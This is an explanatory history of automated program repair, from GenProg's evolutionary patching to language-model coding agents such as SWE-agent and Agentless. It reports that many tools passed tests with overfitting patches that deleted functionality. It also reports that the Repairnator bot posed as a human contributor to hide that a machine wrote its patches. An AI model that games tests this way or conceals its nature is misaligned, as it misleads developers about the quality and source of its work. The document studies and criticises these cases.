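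The researchers ran ten searches in parallel for each bug, for up to 12 hours, and reported repairs for 55 of the 105. Renting the computers cost $403, or $7.32 per repaired bug with the failed attempts included. A successful repair took 96 minutes on average, an hour of which was waiting for the computers to start. The researchers compare their cost with an IBM estimate of $25 for a defect handled while the code is being written. The $7.32 excludes the work of writing the failing test and checking the patch.

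Bugs that developers had rated as severe were no harder for GenProg than others. GenProg did somewhat worse when the human fix had touched many files. But Le Goues and colleagues reported little about whether the patches were correct. They described in detail only two of the 318 different patches that the searches had produced, and left a study of patch quality for later.

### Plausible, correct and overfitting patches

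A plausible patch passes all available tests, whether or not it is correct. A correct patch removes the bug and leaves the program doing what it should. An overfitting patch is plausible but wrong on behaviour the tests don't cover. If `gcd(0, 55)` were the only test, inserting `exit()` after the whole `if` block would be an overfitting patch.

In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015), Zichao Qi, Fan Long, Sara Achour and Martin Rinard of MIT checked the published patches for the 105 bugs against these definitions. They also examined two related tools: RSRepair, which searches at random without evolution, and AE, which tries to avoid testing equivalent patches twice. The last row of the table is for Kali, a tool they wrote for comparison.

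| Tool | Bugs reported as repaired | Bugs with a plausible patch | Bugs with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 of 105 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 of 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 54 of 105 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | none before this study | 27 | 3 |

Most of the 55 repairs failed even the weaker standard, because the scripts that ran the tests were faulty. For libtiff, 73 of the 78 scripts checked only that the program had finished without reporting an error, and did not check the image it produced. For PHP, the script that ran the tests was written in PHP, and GenProg ran it on the patched interpreter, so a patch that damaged PHP badly enough to crash the script could count as a success. Of 196 patches for PHP, only 29 really passed the tests. Faulty tests have since also distorted benchmarks for coding agents.

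Of GenProg's 110 plausible patches, 104 had the same effect as deleting code or returning early from a function. Often the failing test was the only one that used a particular feature, so removing the feature made the failure disappear without making any other test fail. One patch removed a faulty check in libtiff, which brought back a security hole that let attackers run their own code. Another left the compression program gzip unable to decompress ordinary files.

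By the same analysis, the original 2009 version did no better, producing wrong patches for 9 of the 11 bugs in its first two papers. The two correct patches were for example programs of fewer than 30 lines, like `gcd`.

Stronger tests eventually kept out wrong patches but didn't lead GenProg to correct ones. Qi and colleagues repaired the scripts, added tests that exposed each wrong patch, and ran GenProg again. It found 13 new patches for two of the bugs, all of them wrong. After they added tests for those, it found none.

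Part of the explanation is that GenProg could rarely have built a correct patch. A later repair tool, SPR, could in principle produce correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, but GenProg could have produced only 3 of those patches. Qi and colleagues also cite a study of more than 7,000 human commits, in which only 3 to 17% could have been built entirely from lines already in the program. The plastic surgery hypothesis may hold for many single statements, but whole fixes usually need some new code.

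The fitness score was also a poor guide. Most of the bugs had only one failing test, so a candidate close to a repair scored no higher than the unchanged program, and evolution could not favor it. RSRepair reportedly found its patches faster than GenProg, even though it used no evolution.

Kali served as a test of how much GenProg's evolutionary search contributed. It can only remove functionality, by deleting code, forcing an `if` condition to be always true or always false, or adding an early return. It tries fewer than 1,700 patches per bug in a fixed order, and usually takes less than an hour to find one that passes the tests. Kali produced plausible patches for more bugs than GenProg and correct patches for at least as many, so GenProg's copying and crossover had no measurable benefit on these bugs.

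Qi and colleagues thought Kali's incorrect patches could help a programmer find the fault, though they didn't recommend Kali as a way to get correct ones. For 13 of the 24 bugs where Kali's patch was plausible but wrong, the patch changed the same line as the developer's fix.

The developers of GenProg had chosen the 105 bugs, so the sample wasn't biased against their tool. Qi and colleagues expected deletion to work less well on programs with more thorough tests, but another group got similar results with different software. Durieux, Martinez and colleagues examined 42 plausible patches for Java programs and found only 8 that were undoubtedly correct. Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues (2019) titled their talk on a decade of program repair *It Does What You Say, Not What You Mean*.

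### What counts as a good enough patch

In the 2025 retrospective, Le Goues and colleagues accept that tests give only partial evidence of quality. But they call the now usual standard, comparing a patch with the developer's fix, "likely overly restrictive". There are endless ways to fix any bug, and experienced developers often fix the same bug differently.

Their example is a patch for OpenLDAP, a server for company directories and similar data. Attackers could crash the server with badly formed requests. GenProg removed the whole loop that handled large tag numbers, which limited the server to 127 kinds of tag. The official fix kept the loop and removed a faulty check from it. OpenLDAP defines only about 30 tags, so in practice the two versions behave the same way, although a strict comparison would reject GenProg's patch.

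This is a good argument against judging patches by their text, but it justifies few of the 55 repairs. Qi and colleagues compared the patches' behaviour, and they had a test that exposed every patch they called wrong. They also considered the right behaviour clear for all of these bugs, and a patch that leaves gzip unable to decompress files is clearly wrong.

The retrospective also argues that the standard should depend on how people use the patch. Its authors originally imagined a tool that shows patches to developers as suggestions, perhaps attached to a bug report, where even a wrong patch might give someone an idea. Eladawy, Le Goues and Brun tested this in 2024. Developers who saw a correct suggestion were far more likely to fix the bug than those who had only the tests. An overfitting suggestion made success less likely, though the harm was smaller than the benefit of a correct one.

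The overall value of such a tool then depends on how often it is right. GenProg produced plausible but wrong patches for 16 of the 105 bugs and correct patches for 2, so even a fairly small harm from each wrong suggestion could outweigh the benefit of the correct ones. The retrospective also reports, based on informal conversations, that developers in industry have become more willing to correct slightly wrong suggestions since tools like ChatGPT appeared.

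### Repair with no person in the loop

The other use involves no people. An early example is ClearView, a 2009 system that patches a running program without needing its source code. It observes normal runs and learns conditions that always hold in them. When it detects a crash or an attack, it looks for a nearby condition that the harmful input violated and tries patches that act whenever the violation recurs. It keeps a patch if the program then survives.

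An opposing team used ten known security flaws to attack a version of the Firefox browser protected by ClearView. According to Qi and colleagues, ClearView successfully patched nine of the flaws, and at least four of those patches were correct, although the system aimed only to keep the browser running. The patched browser also displayed all 57 harmless web pages that the attackers chose as a test.

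GenProg's developers tried something similar in the 2012 journal article that described the complete method. They imagined a web server with a detector for unusual requests. When the detector raised an alarm, the server would pause and pass the suspicious request to GenProg as a failing test. GenProg would search for a patch, which the server would install without human review before resuming.

For the trial, the server ran a version of PHP with a flaw in its function for replacing text. An attacker could ask it to replace each of 65,538 letters with a string of 65,535 letters. The length of the result was too large for the computer to store and wrapped around to a small negative number, which could let the attacker run their own code. GenProg's patch disabled all single-character replacements, so the function returned the text unchanged when asked to make one. Le Goues and colleagues had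 guided the search with three passing tests, none of which needed a single-character replacement.

They then measured the effect on past traffic, using 130,000 web requests and 12,000 PHP requests. The pauses for repair would have delayed 2% of requests. After the patch, the share of PHP responses that differed by even one byte was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

This was a high degree of autonomy for 2012. Under Feng and colleagues' five user roles, the server's owner would be an observer, with no part in choosing or approving the patch. But the scope was tiny. GenProg changed one condition in one file in response to one known attack, and it didn't have to infer what anyone wanted beyond a server that stayed up and passed its tests.

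The trial also depended on which features the site's visitors used. A site that relied on PHP to turn commas into full stops would have shown wrong prices after the same patch, with no error message. In the retrospective, Le Goues and colleagues still think that removing a feature can be acceptable if the flaw is severe and no operator is available. They note that researchers have paid less attention to fully automatic repair since 2012. They add that its benefits and drawbacks are hard to judge in studies of many bugs at once, because they depend on each system's circumstances.

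## Learning repairs and writing code from examples, 2012 to 2023

GenProg picked its edits at random and used only tests to evaluate them. Programmers had already published a huge number of bug fixes on sites such as GitHub, and from 2012 on, researchers increasingly used these fixes to build tools that favour the changes people tend to make.

### How predictable code is

*On the Naturalness of Software* (Hindle, Barr and colleagues, 2012) measured how repetitive code is. Programming languages permit an endless variety of programs, but people mostly write simple, familiar ones, and a statistical model can learn these habits.

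The researchers used n-gram models, which predict the next token from the few tokens before it. Suppose a large collection of Python code contains `for i in` 100 times, and `range` comes next in 60 of those cases. The model then gives `range` a probability of 0.6. To see how well a model predicts code that it hasn't counted, one can calculate its cross-entropy, the average number of bits of surprise per token:

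$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log_2 P(t_i \mid \text{the tokens just before } t_i)$$

If the model gives every token that actually comes next a probability of 1/8, the cross-entropy is 3 bits, equivalent to choosing among eight equally likely tokens. The cross-entropy of English text was roughly 8 bits, or 256 choices. For Java code it was far lower, in some cases under 2 bits, or fewer than four choices.

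Some of this could be due to Java's strict grammar, with its required brackets and semicolons. But a model trained on one Java project predicted code from other Java projects less well than code from its own, so it had also learned patterns specific to that project. Hindle and colleagues then built a simple tool that suggested the next token in Eclipse, and it improved on Eclipse's existing suggestions.

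A model of programmers' habits also reproduces their bad ones, as ROSE did. But the result suggested that program repair tools could choose among many possible patches by first trying those that look most like human-written code.

### Prophet: putting likely patches first

Qi and colleagues showed in 2015 that most patches that pass the tests are wrong. A tool that stops at the first patch that passes may therefore never reach the correct one, even if it could generate that patch. Long and Rinard, who had both worked on that study, tried to solve this problem with Prophet, which they presented in *Automatic Patch Generation by Learning Correct Code* (2016).

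Prophet generates its candidates in the same way as the researchers' earlier tool SPR, but it sorts them before running any tests. It describes each candidate by a long list of features, which record what the patch changes and how the changed code relates to the code around it. A feature might be that the patch checks a variable that the next statement uses. Each feature has a weight, and the probability of a patch p among all candidates q is

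$$P(p) = \frac{e^{\,w \cdot f(p)}}{\sum_{q} e^{\,w \cdot f(q)}}$$

where f(p) is the list of features and w the list of weights. To learn the weights, Prophet goes through past human fixes and adjusts them until the programmer's actual patch tends to score higher than the other patches that the tool could have made at that point.

Suppose a program crashes at `order.cancel()` when there is no order. One candidate deletes the line and another first checks that an order exists. With invented weights of −1 for the deletion and 2 for the check, their probabilities are about 5% and 95%. Prophet therefore tests the second candidate first, whereas Kali would have deleted the line.

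Long and Rinard tested Prophet on 69 of the 105 bugs from the GenProg study and found correct patches for more of them than SPR had. Both systems used the same set of candidate patches, so the improvement came from the order in which Prophet tried them. Prophet still couldn't produce a patch outside that set, and because it accepted any patch that passed the tests, it could accept an overfitting patch that looked ordinary.

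### Getafix: one pattern from two edits

Facebook wanted repairs within seconds, which left no time to test thousands of candidates. *Getafix* (Bader, Scott and colleagues, 2019) describes a tool that learns from past fixes for one specific kind of warning from a static analyser, a program that looks for faults in code without running it. Facebook's analyser, Infer, often warns that a variable may be null, meaning that it refers to nothing. The program crashes if it calls a function on a null variable.

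Getafix first parses the old and new versions of each fixed file into trees that represent the code's structure. This lets it recognise when a programmer has only moved a function, which a line-by-line comparison would treat as one deletion and one insertion. It then extracts the individual edits and looks for what they have in common. The two Java edits below are adapted from Facebook's *Getafix*, a shorter article for engineers.

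```java
// Edit 1, before
dog.drink();
// Edit 1, after
if (dog == null) return;
dog.drink();

// Edit 2, before
cat.sleep();
// Edit 2, after
if (cat == null) return;
cat.sleep();
```

Getafix compares the edits position by position. It keeps whatever is the same in both and puts a numbered hole wherever they differ. `dog` and `cat` become the hole `h0`, and `drink` and `sleep` become `h1`. When the pair `dog` and `cat` turns up again in the null check, Getafix uses `h0` again. The method is called anti-unification, and it gives this pattern:

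```java
// Before
h0.h1();
// After
if (h0 == null) return;
h0.h1();
```

Because `h0` appears in both lines, the pattern records that programmers check the same variable they are about to use. If Infer warns about the line `mListView.clearListeners();`, Getafix fills `h0` with `mListView` and `h1` with `clearListeners`, and inserts `if (mListView == null) return;` above the line.

Given many edits, Getafix repeatedly merges the two patterns that lose the least detail when combined, until a single very general one remains. It stores every pattern it made along the way, which matters because the most general ones are often useless. For example, if one of the merged edits puts the null check before something other than a function call, the pattern loses the line `h0.h1();` and specifies only that a null check goes somewhere, so the check could go below the faulty line as well as above it.

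Several patterns usually fit a warning, so Getafix scores each pattern by multiplying three numbers: the share of past fixes that used the pattern, the share of those fixes that applied it at this distance from the warning, and a measure of how few places in the code the pattern fits. Bader and colleagues illustrate the calculation with assumed values for the line above.

| Candidate fix | Share of past fixes | Share at this distance | Fits one place in | Score |
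|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early return before a function call | 0.02 | 0.9 | 200 | 3.6 |
| Null check inside the expression | 0.05 | 0.95 | 40 | 1.9 |
| Early return with no surrounding code | 0.03 | 0.5 | 20 | 0.3 |

The first pattern ranks highest even though it is the rarest, because a pattern that fits few places is more likely to suit the ones it fits.

Bader and colleagues tested Getafix on 1,268 past fixes for six kinds of warning. Its first suggestion matched the human fix exactly in 381 cases (30%), and one of its first five did in 526 (41%). The first suggestion matched 91% of the time for warnings about an inefficient way of creating number objects, which nearly everyone fixes in the same few ways, but only 12% of the time for null warnings. Even an added comment counted as a mismatch, so programmers would have accepted more suggestions than these figures indicate.

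### The first deployments

At Facebook, Getafix showed developers its top suggestion for a null warning only if the change made Infer's warning go away, which it did 84% of the time. In the first three months, developers dealt with about 250 warnings that came with a suggestion. They accepted the suggestion for 106 of them (42%) and wrote an equivalent fix themselves for another 9%. The 250 don't include warnings that developers ignored, so they may have accepted a smaller share of all the suggestions they were shown.

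Getafix didn't run any tests. An early return, also one of the three tricks Kali used to make failing tests pass, can silence a warning by skipping work the program should have done. Bader and colleagues acknowledge this risk and rely on a human reviewer to notice it. This seems reasonable for a one- or two-line suggestion shown next to the warning, where a programmer can see everything at once.

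Facebook's SapFix automated more of the repair process. It started from crashes found by Sapienz, a tool that automatically tests the company's apps. According to Facebook's *Finding and fixing software bugs automatically with SapFix and Sapienz*, SapFix could undo the change that had introduced the crash, apply a template drawn from past human fixes, or, if no template fitted, try small random changes much as GenProg did. It then checked that the patched app compiled, that the crash was gone and that no new crashes had appeared. Facebook reported that Getafix supplied about half of the candidate fixes that SapFix considered valid, and that about 80% of Getafix's candidates passed all tests.

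SapFix sent the tested patches to an engineer and could merge one only if she accepted it. It discarded the rest. Facebook announced in 2018 that engineers had accepted some of SapFix's patches and that these had gone into production. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the engineer was an approver, with no part in the work until she received a finished fix.

Repairnator applied automatic repair to open-source projects outside the organization that built the tool. It monitored their continuous integration, and whenever a project's tests failed, it tried to produce a patch and propose it to the developers. *Repairnator patches programs automatically* counts such a patch as competitive with human work if the bot finds it before a human does and the developers consider it good enough to merge. Earlier studies had failed the first condition because they used bugs that people had fixed years before.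 By October 2018, developers had permanently merged five of Repairnator's patches, according to *Human-competitive Patches in Automatic Program Repair with Repairnator* (2018).

Repairnator submitted its pull requests under a fake human identity, so the developers didn't know that a machine had written the patches. *Repairnator patches programs automatically* (2019) justifies this as a way to avoid an "anti-machine reaction". It made the test fairer in one respect, since the developers judged the patches as they would a colleague's. But it also hid from them a good reason to check for overfitting, which is much more common in machine-written patches than in human ones. Five patches are also too few to show how often such a bot would be useful.

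Bloomberg, the financial data company, focused on when and to whom a tool should show its patches. Its tool B-Assist, which Williams and colleagues described in *User-Centric Deployment of Automated Program Repair at Bloomberg* (2023), added suggestions to pull requests that engineers were already working on, so they knew the code and could accept the change on the usual review page. In the trial, engineers accepted up to about 75% of suggestions, much higher than Facebook's 42%. But the tools handled different problems, so the two rates are weak evidence of which patches were better.

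### Repair as translation

Getafix could only learn patterns it could express with holes. Other researchers trained neural networks to rewrite the faulty code directly. *A Systematic Literature Review on Large Language Models for Automated Program Repair* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes this approach as neural machine translation from buggy code to corrected code. The network's encoder turns the faulty function into lists of numbers, and its decoder uses these to write the corrected function one token at a time.

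In *An Empirical Study on Learning Bug-Fixing Patches in the Wild*, Tufano, Watson and colleagues (2018) trained such a network on bug fixes from GitHub. Programmers keep inventing new names, and a network can't learn a word it has never seen, so they replaced most names with placeholders, such as `VAR_1` for the first variable, and put the real names back afterwards. The network reproduced the developer's fix in 9% of cases with a single attempt and in up to 50% with many.

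This method needs pairs of faulty and corrected code, and clean pairs are hard to collect because commits often mix a fix with other changes. A language model can learn from any code, without such pairs.

### Codex and the pass@k score

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) presented Codex, a version of OpenAI's GPT language model trained further on code. The researchers collected Python files from 54 million public GitHub repositories and removed those that looked machine-generated or had extremely long lines, which left 159 gigabytes. Like Hindle's n-gram models, Codex was trained to predict the next token, but it could use much more of the preceding text. The largest version had 12 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

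Starting from a model that had already learned English made training faster but, to the researchers' surprise, didn't improve the final result. They suspected that the lack of improvement was due to the large amount of code in the training data.

To test Codex, its developers wrote 164 small programming problems by hand, called HumanEval. Each contains the first line of a function and a docstring, which describes in ordinary language what the function should do. The model writes the rest, and an average of 7.7 tests per problem check it. The developers wrote new problems because solutions to existing ones were already on GitHub, and so probably in the training data. They ran the model's answers in an isolated environment, as GenProg's developers had recommended for candidate repairs.

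A language model can give a different answer each time, so the score depends on how many attempts it gets. The measure pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts passes all the tests. One way to estimate it would be to generate k answers per problem and see whether any passes, but luck would strongly affect the result. Chen and colleagues instead generated n = 200 answers per problem and counted the number c that passed. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ ways to choose k answers from n, and $\binom{n-c}{k}$ of these contain only failures. The probability that a random choice includes at least one success is therefore

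$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

and the overall score is the average over all problems.

Suppose a model writes five answers to a problem and two pass. Of the 10 possible pairs of answers, 3 contain only failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 3/10, or 0.7. For a single attempt, pass@1 is 1 − 3/5, or 0.4. If none of the five answers to a second problem pass, its pass@2 is 0, and the average pass@2 over the two problems is 0.35.

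Calculating pass@2 from the success rate of 0.4 as 1 − 0.6², which gives 0.64, is a shortcut that underestimates pass@2 on average. If a model solves a problem half the time, its true pass@2 is 0.75. With two samples, there is a 25% chance that neither passes, a 50% chance that one does and a 25% chance that both do. The shortcut gives 0, 0.75 and 1 in these cases, which averages 0.625. The formula gives 0, 1 and 1, which averages 0.75.

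| Model | Parameters | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabnine, a completion tool of the time | Not stated | 2.6% | 4.4% | 7.6% |
| GPT-J, trained mostly on ordinary text | 6 billion | 11.6% | 15.7% | 27.7% |
| Codex, small version | 300 million | 13.2% | 20.4% | 36.3% |
| Codex, largest version | 12 billion | 28.8% | 46.8% | 72.3% |

Training on code mattered. The small Codex model did better than GPT-J, which had twenty times as many parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-3, which had no special training on code, solved none of the problems.

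The last column is the least relevant to a programmer, because it assumes that someone has tests that can identify a correct answer among a hundred. Chen and colleagues measured how much such tests helped. A version of Codex with extra training on correct functions solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt. When it generated a hundred answers per problem, picking the one it rated most probable solved 44.5%. Using the tests to pick solved 77.5%, so the model often wrote a correct answer that its own probabilities failed to identify.

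Codex was also poor at combining steps. The researchers built tasks from simple operations on text, such as converting it to lower case and then removing every third character. Each additional operation cut the success rate by a factor of two to three, whereas a person who can carry out two such steps can usually carry out ten. Codex also wrote worse code than it was capable of when the code it had to continue contained subtle bugs, even if the instructions asked for correct code. One would expect this from a model trained to continue text plausibly, since a file with bugs at the top often has more further down.

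*A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023) already lists a model with a pass@1 of 69.5% on HumanEval, close to the score Codex needed a hundred attempts per problem to reach. Tests made from real bug reports in whole repositories have since largely replaced HumanEval for measuring progress.

### Copilot and the programmer's part

A separate version of Codex powered GitHub Copilot, which GitHub released as a preview in 2021. A programmer might type the first line of a function in her editor, or a comment about what it should do, and Copilot would show a possible continuation in grey. She could accept it with one key and then edit it, or ignore it and keep typing.

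Completion tools had existed for decades, but they had mostly finished a single name or line. Copilot could write a whole function, including one that nobody on the project had written before. This gave it a much larger scope than earlier completion tools, and in some ways a larger one than GenProg, which could only rearrange existing statements. Copilot had very little autonomy, since it didn't run its code or save anything without the programmer's consent. This is level 4 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the computer recommends one option and the human decides. GenProg's self-repairing web server had been far more autonomous in 2012, but its task was much smaller.

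As a result, programmers wrote less code and had to read more that they hadn't thought through themselves. Getafix had at least checked that a fix removed the warning before showing it, but with Copilot, programmers had to check the code themselves. Chen and colleagues warned that Codex's suggestions could look correct, especially to beginners, without doing what the user wanted. They also expected people to find it harder to stay vigilant as the models improved, because a tool that is usually right gives them less reason to check.

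Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) tested whether Copilot saved time in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*. They hired 95 freelance programmers to write a simple web server in JavaScript as fast as they could, and gave Copilot to a randomly chosen group. Among those who finished, the Copilot group took 71 minutes on average and the others took 161, a reduction of 55.8%. The confidence interval was wide, from 21% to 89%. Slightly more people in the Copilot group finished, but that difference could have been due to chance.

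Random assignment makes this good evidence that Copilot sped up that particular task. But a small web server is an almost ideal task for a language model, because public repositories contain thousands of similar programs. The participants wrote new code, so they didn't have to understand an existing program, and nobody had to maintain the result. Several of the researchers worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which sold Copilot. Later studies of larger projects produced more mixed results.

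### Repair by language model

Language models also gave researchers a new way to repair bugs. *Less Training, More Repairing Please* (2022), by Xia and Zhang, introduced AlphaRepair, which treats a repair as filling in a blank. It uses CodeBERT, a model trained to restore randomly hidden tokens in code, which can therefore use the text both before and after a gap.

Suppose a shop gives a discount on orders of 100 euros or more, but a programmer wrote this:

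```python
if total > 100:
    apply_discount()
```

AlphaRepair might hide the whole suspicious line, everything after its beginning, or only the comparison, which leaves `if total ___ 100:`. CodeBERT then generates ways to fill the gap, among them `>=`, `<` and `==`. AlphaRepair ranks the completed lines by the probability the model assigns them and runs the tests on each in turn. The original `>` would fail a test with an order of exactly 100 euros, and `==` would fail one with an order of 150.

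Unlike Prophet, Getafix and the translation networks, AlphaRepair needed no examples of bug fixes. It used a model that had learned what code normally looks like and could suggest what probably belonged in a gap, a direct use of the predictability that Hindle and colleagues had measured. Xia and Zhang reported that AlphaRepair did better than the best existing repair tools, including those trained on past fixes, on Defects4J, a standard collection of bugs from open-source Java programs.

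AlphaRepair did not use the error messages from failed attempts. Xia and Zhang added this in ChatRepair, which they presented in *Keep the Conversation Going* (2023). It works with ChatGPT, OpenAI's conversational model, in a loop:

1. A script sends the model the faulty code, the name of the failing test and the error message.
2. The model writes a patch, and the script compiles it and runs the tests.
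3. If a test fails, the script sends the patch back with the new error message and requests another attempt. After a few rounds without success, it starts a fresh conversation.
4. If all tests pass, the script requests variations of the patch.

In the discount example, a first attempt with `==` would fail for the order of 150 euros. The next request would include that failure, which could help the model avoid repeating the mistake. The last step matters because a plausible patch may still overfit, and several variations give a reviewer a better chance of finding a correct one.

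ChatRepair fixed 162 of 337 bugs from Defects4J at a cost of $0.42 each, counting only patches that Xia and Zhang judged correct. GenProg had produced correct patches for 2 of 105 bugs with $403 of computer rental, or about $200 per bug. The improvement is large, but the comparison favours ChatRepair. Each of its 337 bugs lay within a single function, which the script gave to the model, while GenProg had to search whole programs. The correct fixes had also been public for years, so ChatGPT may have seen some of them in training. Yang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of LLM-based Automated Program Repair*, count such leakage among the problems in evaluating these tools.

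Researchers soon moved on from both designs. Yang and colleagues classify 63 repair systems from January 2022 to June 2025. Of the new systems in 2023, six relied on a well-chosen prompt alone, and in none did the model choose the next step. In the first half of 2025, two new systems relied on a prompt alone, and in seven the model chose the next step. ChatRepair falls between these two types, because the model wrote the patches but a fixed script chose the function, ran the tests and set when to stop.

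## Agents that take a bug report and return a change, from 2023

ChatRepair's script gave the model a faulty function and a failing test. A customer who reports that her account page is broken supplies neither, so a system that starts from her report also has to find the fault and work out how to test for it. Research on this larger task grew rapidly after October 2023, when a group at Princeton and Chicago published a way to measure how well systems perform it.

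### Real bug reports as test problems

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench*, a set of 2,294 tasks, from the histories of 12 popular Python projects. They started with about 90,000 pull requests and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue (a bug report or feature request posted on GitHub) and changed the project's test files. For each, they ran the new tests on the project as it was before the change, then again after applying the rest of the change. A pull request became a task only if at least one test went from failing to passing and the project installed and ran without errors.

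A system gets the text of the issue and the old version of the project, and must return a patch. It has no access to the new tests, which are used only to score the patch, whereas GenProg could run the failing test on every candidate. To count as a solution, the patch must make the failing tests pass without breaking the tests of existing features (51 in a typical task). A patch that passes the hidden tests is plausible but not necessarily correct.

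Each HumanEval task was to write a single function. In SWE-bench, the average issue has 195 words, the average project has 438,000 lines in about 3,000 files, and the average human fix adds or removes 33 lines. Whole projects were too long for the models of the time, so Jimenez and colleagues chose files for the model to read using BM25, a standard search method that ranks files by the words they share with a query. Anthropic's Claude 2 did best, solving 1.96% of the tasks.

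The difficulty was partly in finding the right code. In almost half the tasks, BM25 with a limit of 27,000 tokens retrieved none of the files that the human fix had changed. A higher limit let in more of the right files, but Claude 2's score fell, apparently because the extra code distracted it. Claude 2 still failed at most tasks when it was given exactly the right files, solving 4.8% of them, or 5.9% when the files were cut down to the lines around the human's edits.

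Unlike a model that answers only once, an agent can use what it finds in one file to decide which to open next, and it can react to error messages. *Agentic AI Software Engineers* (2025) traces the wave of programming agents to the announcement of Devin, a commercial "AI software engineer" from Cognition Labs. Several research groups presented their own agents at about the same time.

### One run from issue to patch

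One of these was SWE-agent, from the Princeton group behind SWE-bench. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical run. Suppose the shop's crash is reported in an issue titled "Account page fails for new customers", which includes the last line of the error message, `ZeroDivisionError`.

1. *Reading the issue.* The scaffold sends the model the issue, instructions for the available commands and an example of a completed run. At every step, the model writes a short "thought" and one command.
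2. *Searching the repository.* The model searches the project for the account page, opens the file and finds a call to `average`. A second search finds the function itself.
3. *Reproducing the bug.* It creates a small script that calls `average([])` and runs it. The same error appears, so this is probably the right place.
4. *Editing.* It rewrites the function to return 0 for an empty list, which is a guess, because the benchmark provides nobody to ask.
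5. *Running tests.* It runs the script again, which now prints 0, and may run some of the project's existing tests. If something fails, it goes back to searching or editing.
6. *Stopping.* It issues a command to submit, and the scaffold saves the difference between the old and new files as the patch. If a run exceeds its budget of $4, the scaffold submits whatever edits exist.

Some runs searched first and others reproduced the bug first. From the fifth step on, the successful runs mostly alternated between editing and running Python.

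The guess counts as right only if it passes the hidden tests. If the shop's programmer had chosen a "no value" marker and written a test for it, the agent's 0 would fail. *Agentless* (Xia, Deng and colleagues, 2024) reports this sort of problem in SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 mostly self-contained bug fixes. In 10% of its tasks, the issue left out something the solution needed, such as the exact wording of a new error message.

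### An interface designed for a model

Yang and colleagues left the model, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, unchanged and tried to improve its results by giving it better tools. Programmers often work in a Linux shell, where they type commands, many with dozens of options, and read the output. Some commands print pages of irrelevant text, and others change a file without printing anything, so the model gets no sign of whether an edit worked.

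SWE-agent adds a few simpler commands. Its search command shows results only if there are 50 or fewer, and otherwise suggests a narrower query. The file viewer shows 100 numbered lines at a time. The edit command replaces a range of lines and runs a linter, a program that checks code for obvious errors. If the edit has broken the syntax, SWE-agent discards it and shows the model the error. Otherwise, it displays the edited lines. SWE-agent also reduces all but the last five outputs to one line each to save space.

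The researchers then changed one part at a time and ran each version on SWE-bench Lite.

| Version | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Complete SWE-agent | 18.0% |
| No example of a completed run | 16.3% |
| No special search commands | 15.7% |
| No syntax check on edits | 15.0% |
| All earlier output kept in full | 15.0% |
| Viewer shows 30 lines | 14.3% |
| Viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% |
| Search results shown one at a time | 12.0% |
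| No special edit command | 10.3% |
| Ordinary Linux shell only | 11.0% |

One percentage point is three tasks, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The edit command made the biggest difference, at 23 tasks. The search that showed results one at a time, modelled on the search in editors for human programmers, did worse than no special search. A person skips ahead when the results look unpromising, but the model tended to go through every result and could use up its budget.

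On the full benchmark, SWE-agent solved 12.5% of the tasks, whereas GPT-4 Turbo solved 1.3% when it gave a single answer using files retrieved with BM25. The agent's successful runs cost $1.59 on average, about twelve times as much as the single answers.

### Searching by program structure

In *AutoCodeRover*, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2024) thought an agent should use a program's structure instead of treating a project as a collection of files. Their agent parses the code into trees, as Getafix did, so the model can request a class or function by name. A request for a class returns only an outline, to save space. The model can make several requests at once. After reading the results, it either makes more requests or chooses the places to change. A second agent then writes the patch.

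One task came from Django, a framework for building websites. It was to make a form field called `ModelChoiceField` include the rejected value in its error message. The model requested the code for that class, for a similar one called `ModelMultipleChoiceField`, and for a `clean` function in the first class. That function did not exist, but the outline listed two others, `to_python` and `validate`, and the model requested both. The error came from `to_python`, so the model inserted the value there in the way the similar class already did. The patch differed from the developers' fix but passed their tests.

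AutoCodeRover solved 19% of SWE-bench Lite at $0.43 per task, while SWE-agent solved 18% at $2.51. On the quarter of SWE-bench that Cognition had used to test Devin, Devin solved 13.9%, SWE-agent 13.5% and AutoCodeRover 12.6%. These scores are too close to show which design was best. AutoCodeRover and SWE-agent also solved partly different tasks in the Lite set, with 26 solved only by AutoCodeRover and 23 only by SWE-agent.

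Zhang, Ruan and colleagues also checked whether patches that passed the hidden tests were correct, which the reports on Devin and SWE-agent had not done. Over three attempts per task, AutoCodeRover produced patches that passed the tests for 78 of the 300 tasks, and the researchers judged that 51 of these had a correct patch. That share is far higher than GenProg's 2 out of 18, but a third of the tasks with passing patches had no correct one. Some patches fixed only the example named in the issue when the same fault affected other cases. Nearly all the wrong patches changed the right function.

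RepairAgent, from the same period, worked on Java bugs from Defects4J with its own tools for reading and searching code, writing patches and running tests. *HAFixAgent* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that it correctly fixed 164 of 835 bugs with the older model GPT-3.5. OpenHands, which began as OpenDevin, an open-source alternative to Devin, was meant as a more general agent for many kinds of complex tasks.

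### Agentless and the freedom to choose the next step

Xia and colleagues, who included the developers of ChatRepair, doubted that the model needed to choose its own steps. An agent might take 30 or 40 of them, they argued, and one wrong turn could mislead all the later ones. Their alternative, Agentless, always goes through the same three phases:

- *Localisation.* The model reads the issue and a list of the project's files and names the suspicious ones, and a search for code similar to the issue text suggests others. Agentless keeps three files. The model picks classes and functions from outlines of these, then reads the full code and picks the places to edit. It does this last step four times, because the answers vary.
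- *Repair.* The model writes ten patches for each of the four sets of places.
- *Selection.* The model writes test scripts for the reported bug, and Agentless discards those that don't reproduce it in the old code. It keeps the patches that break the fewest existing tests and, if possible, pass the most common of the new scripts. From these it submits the patch that the model wrote most often.

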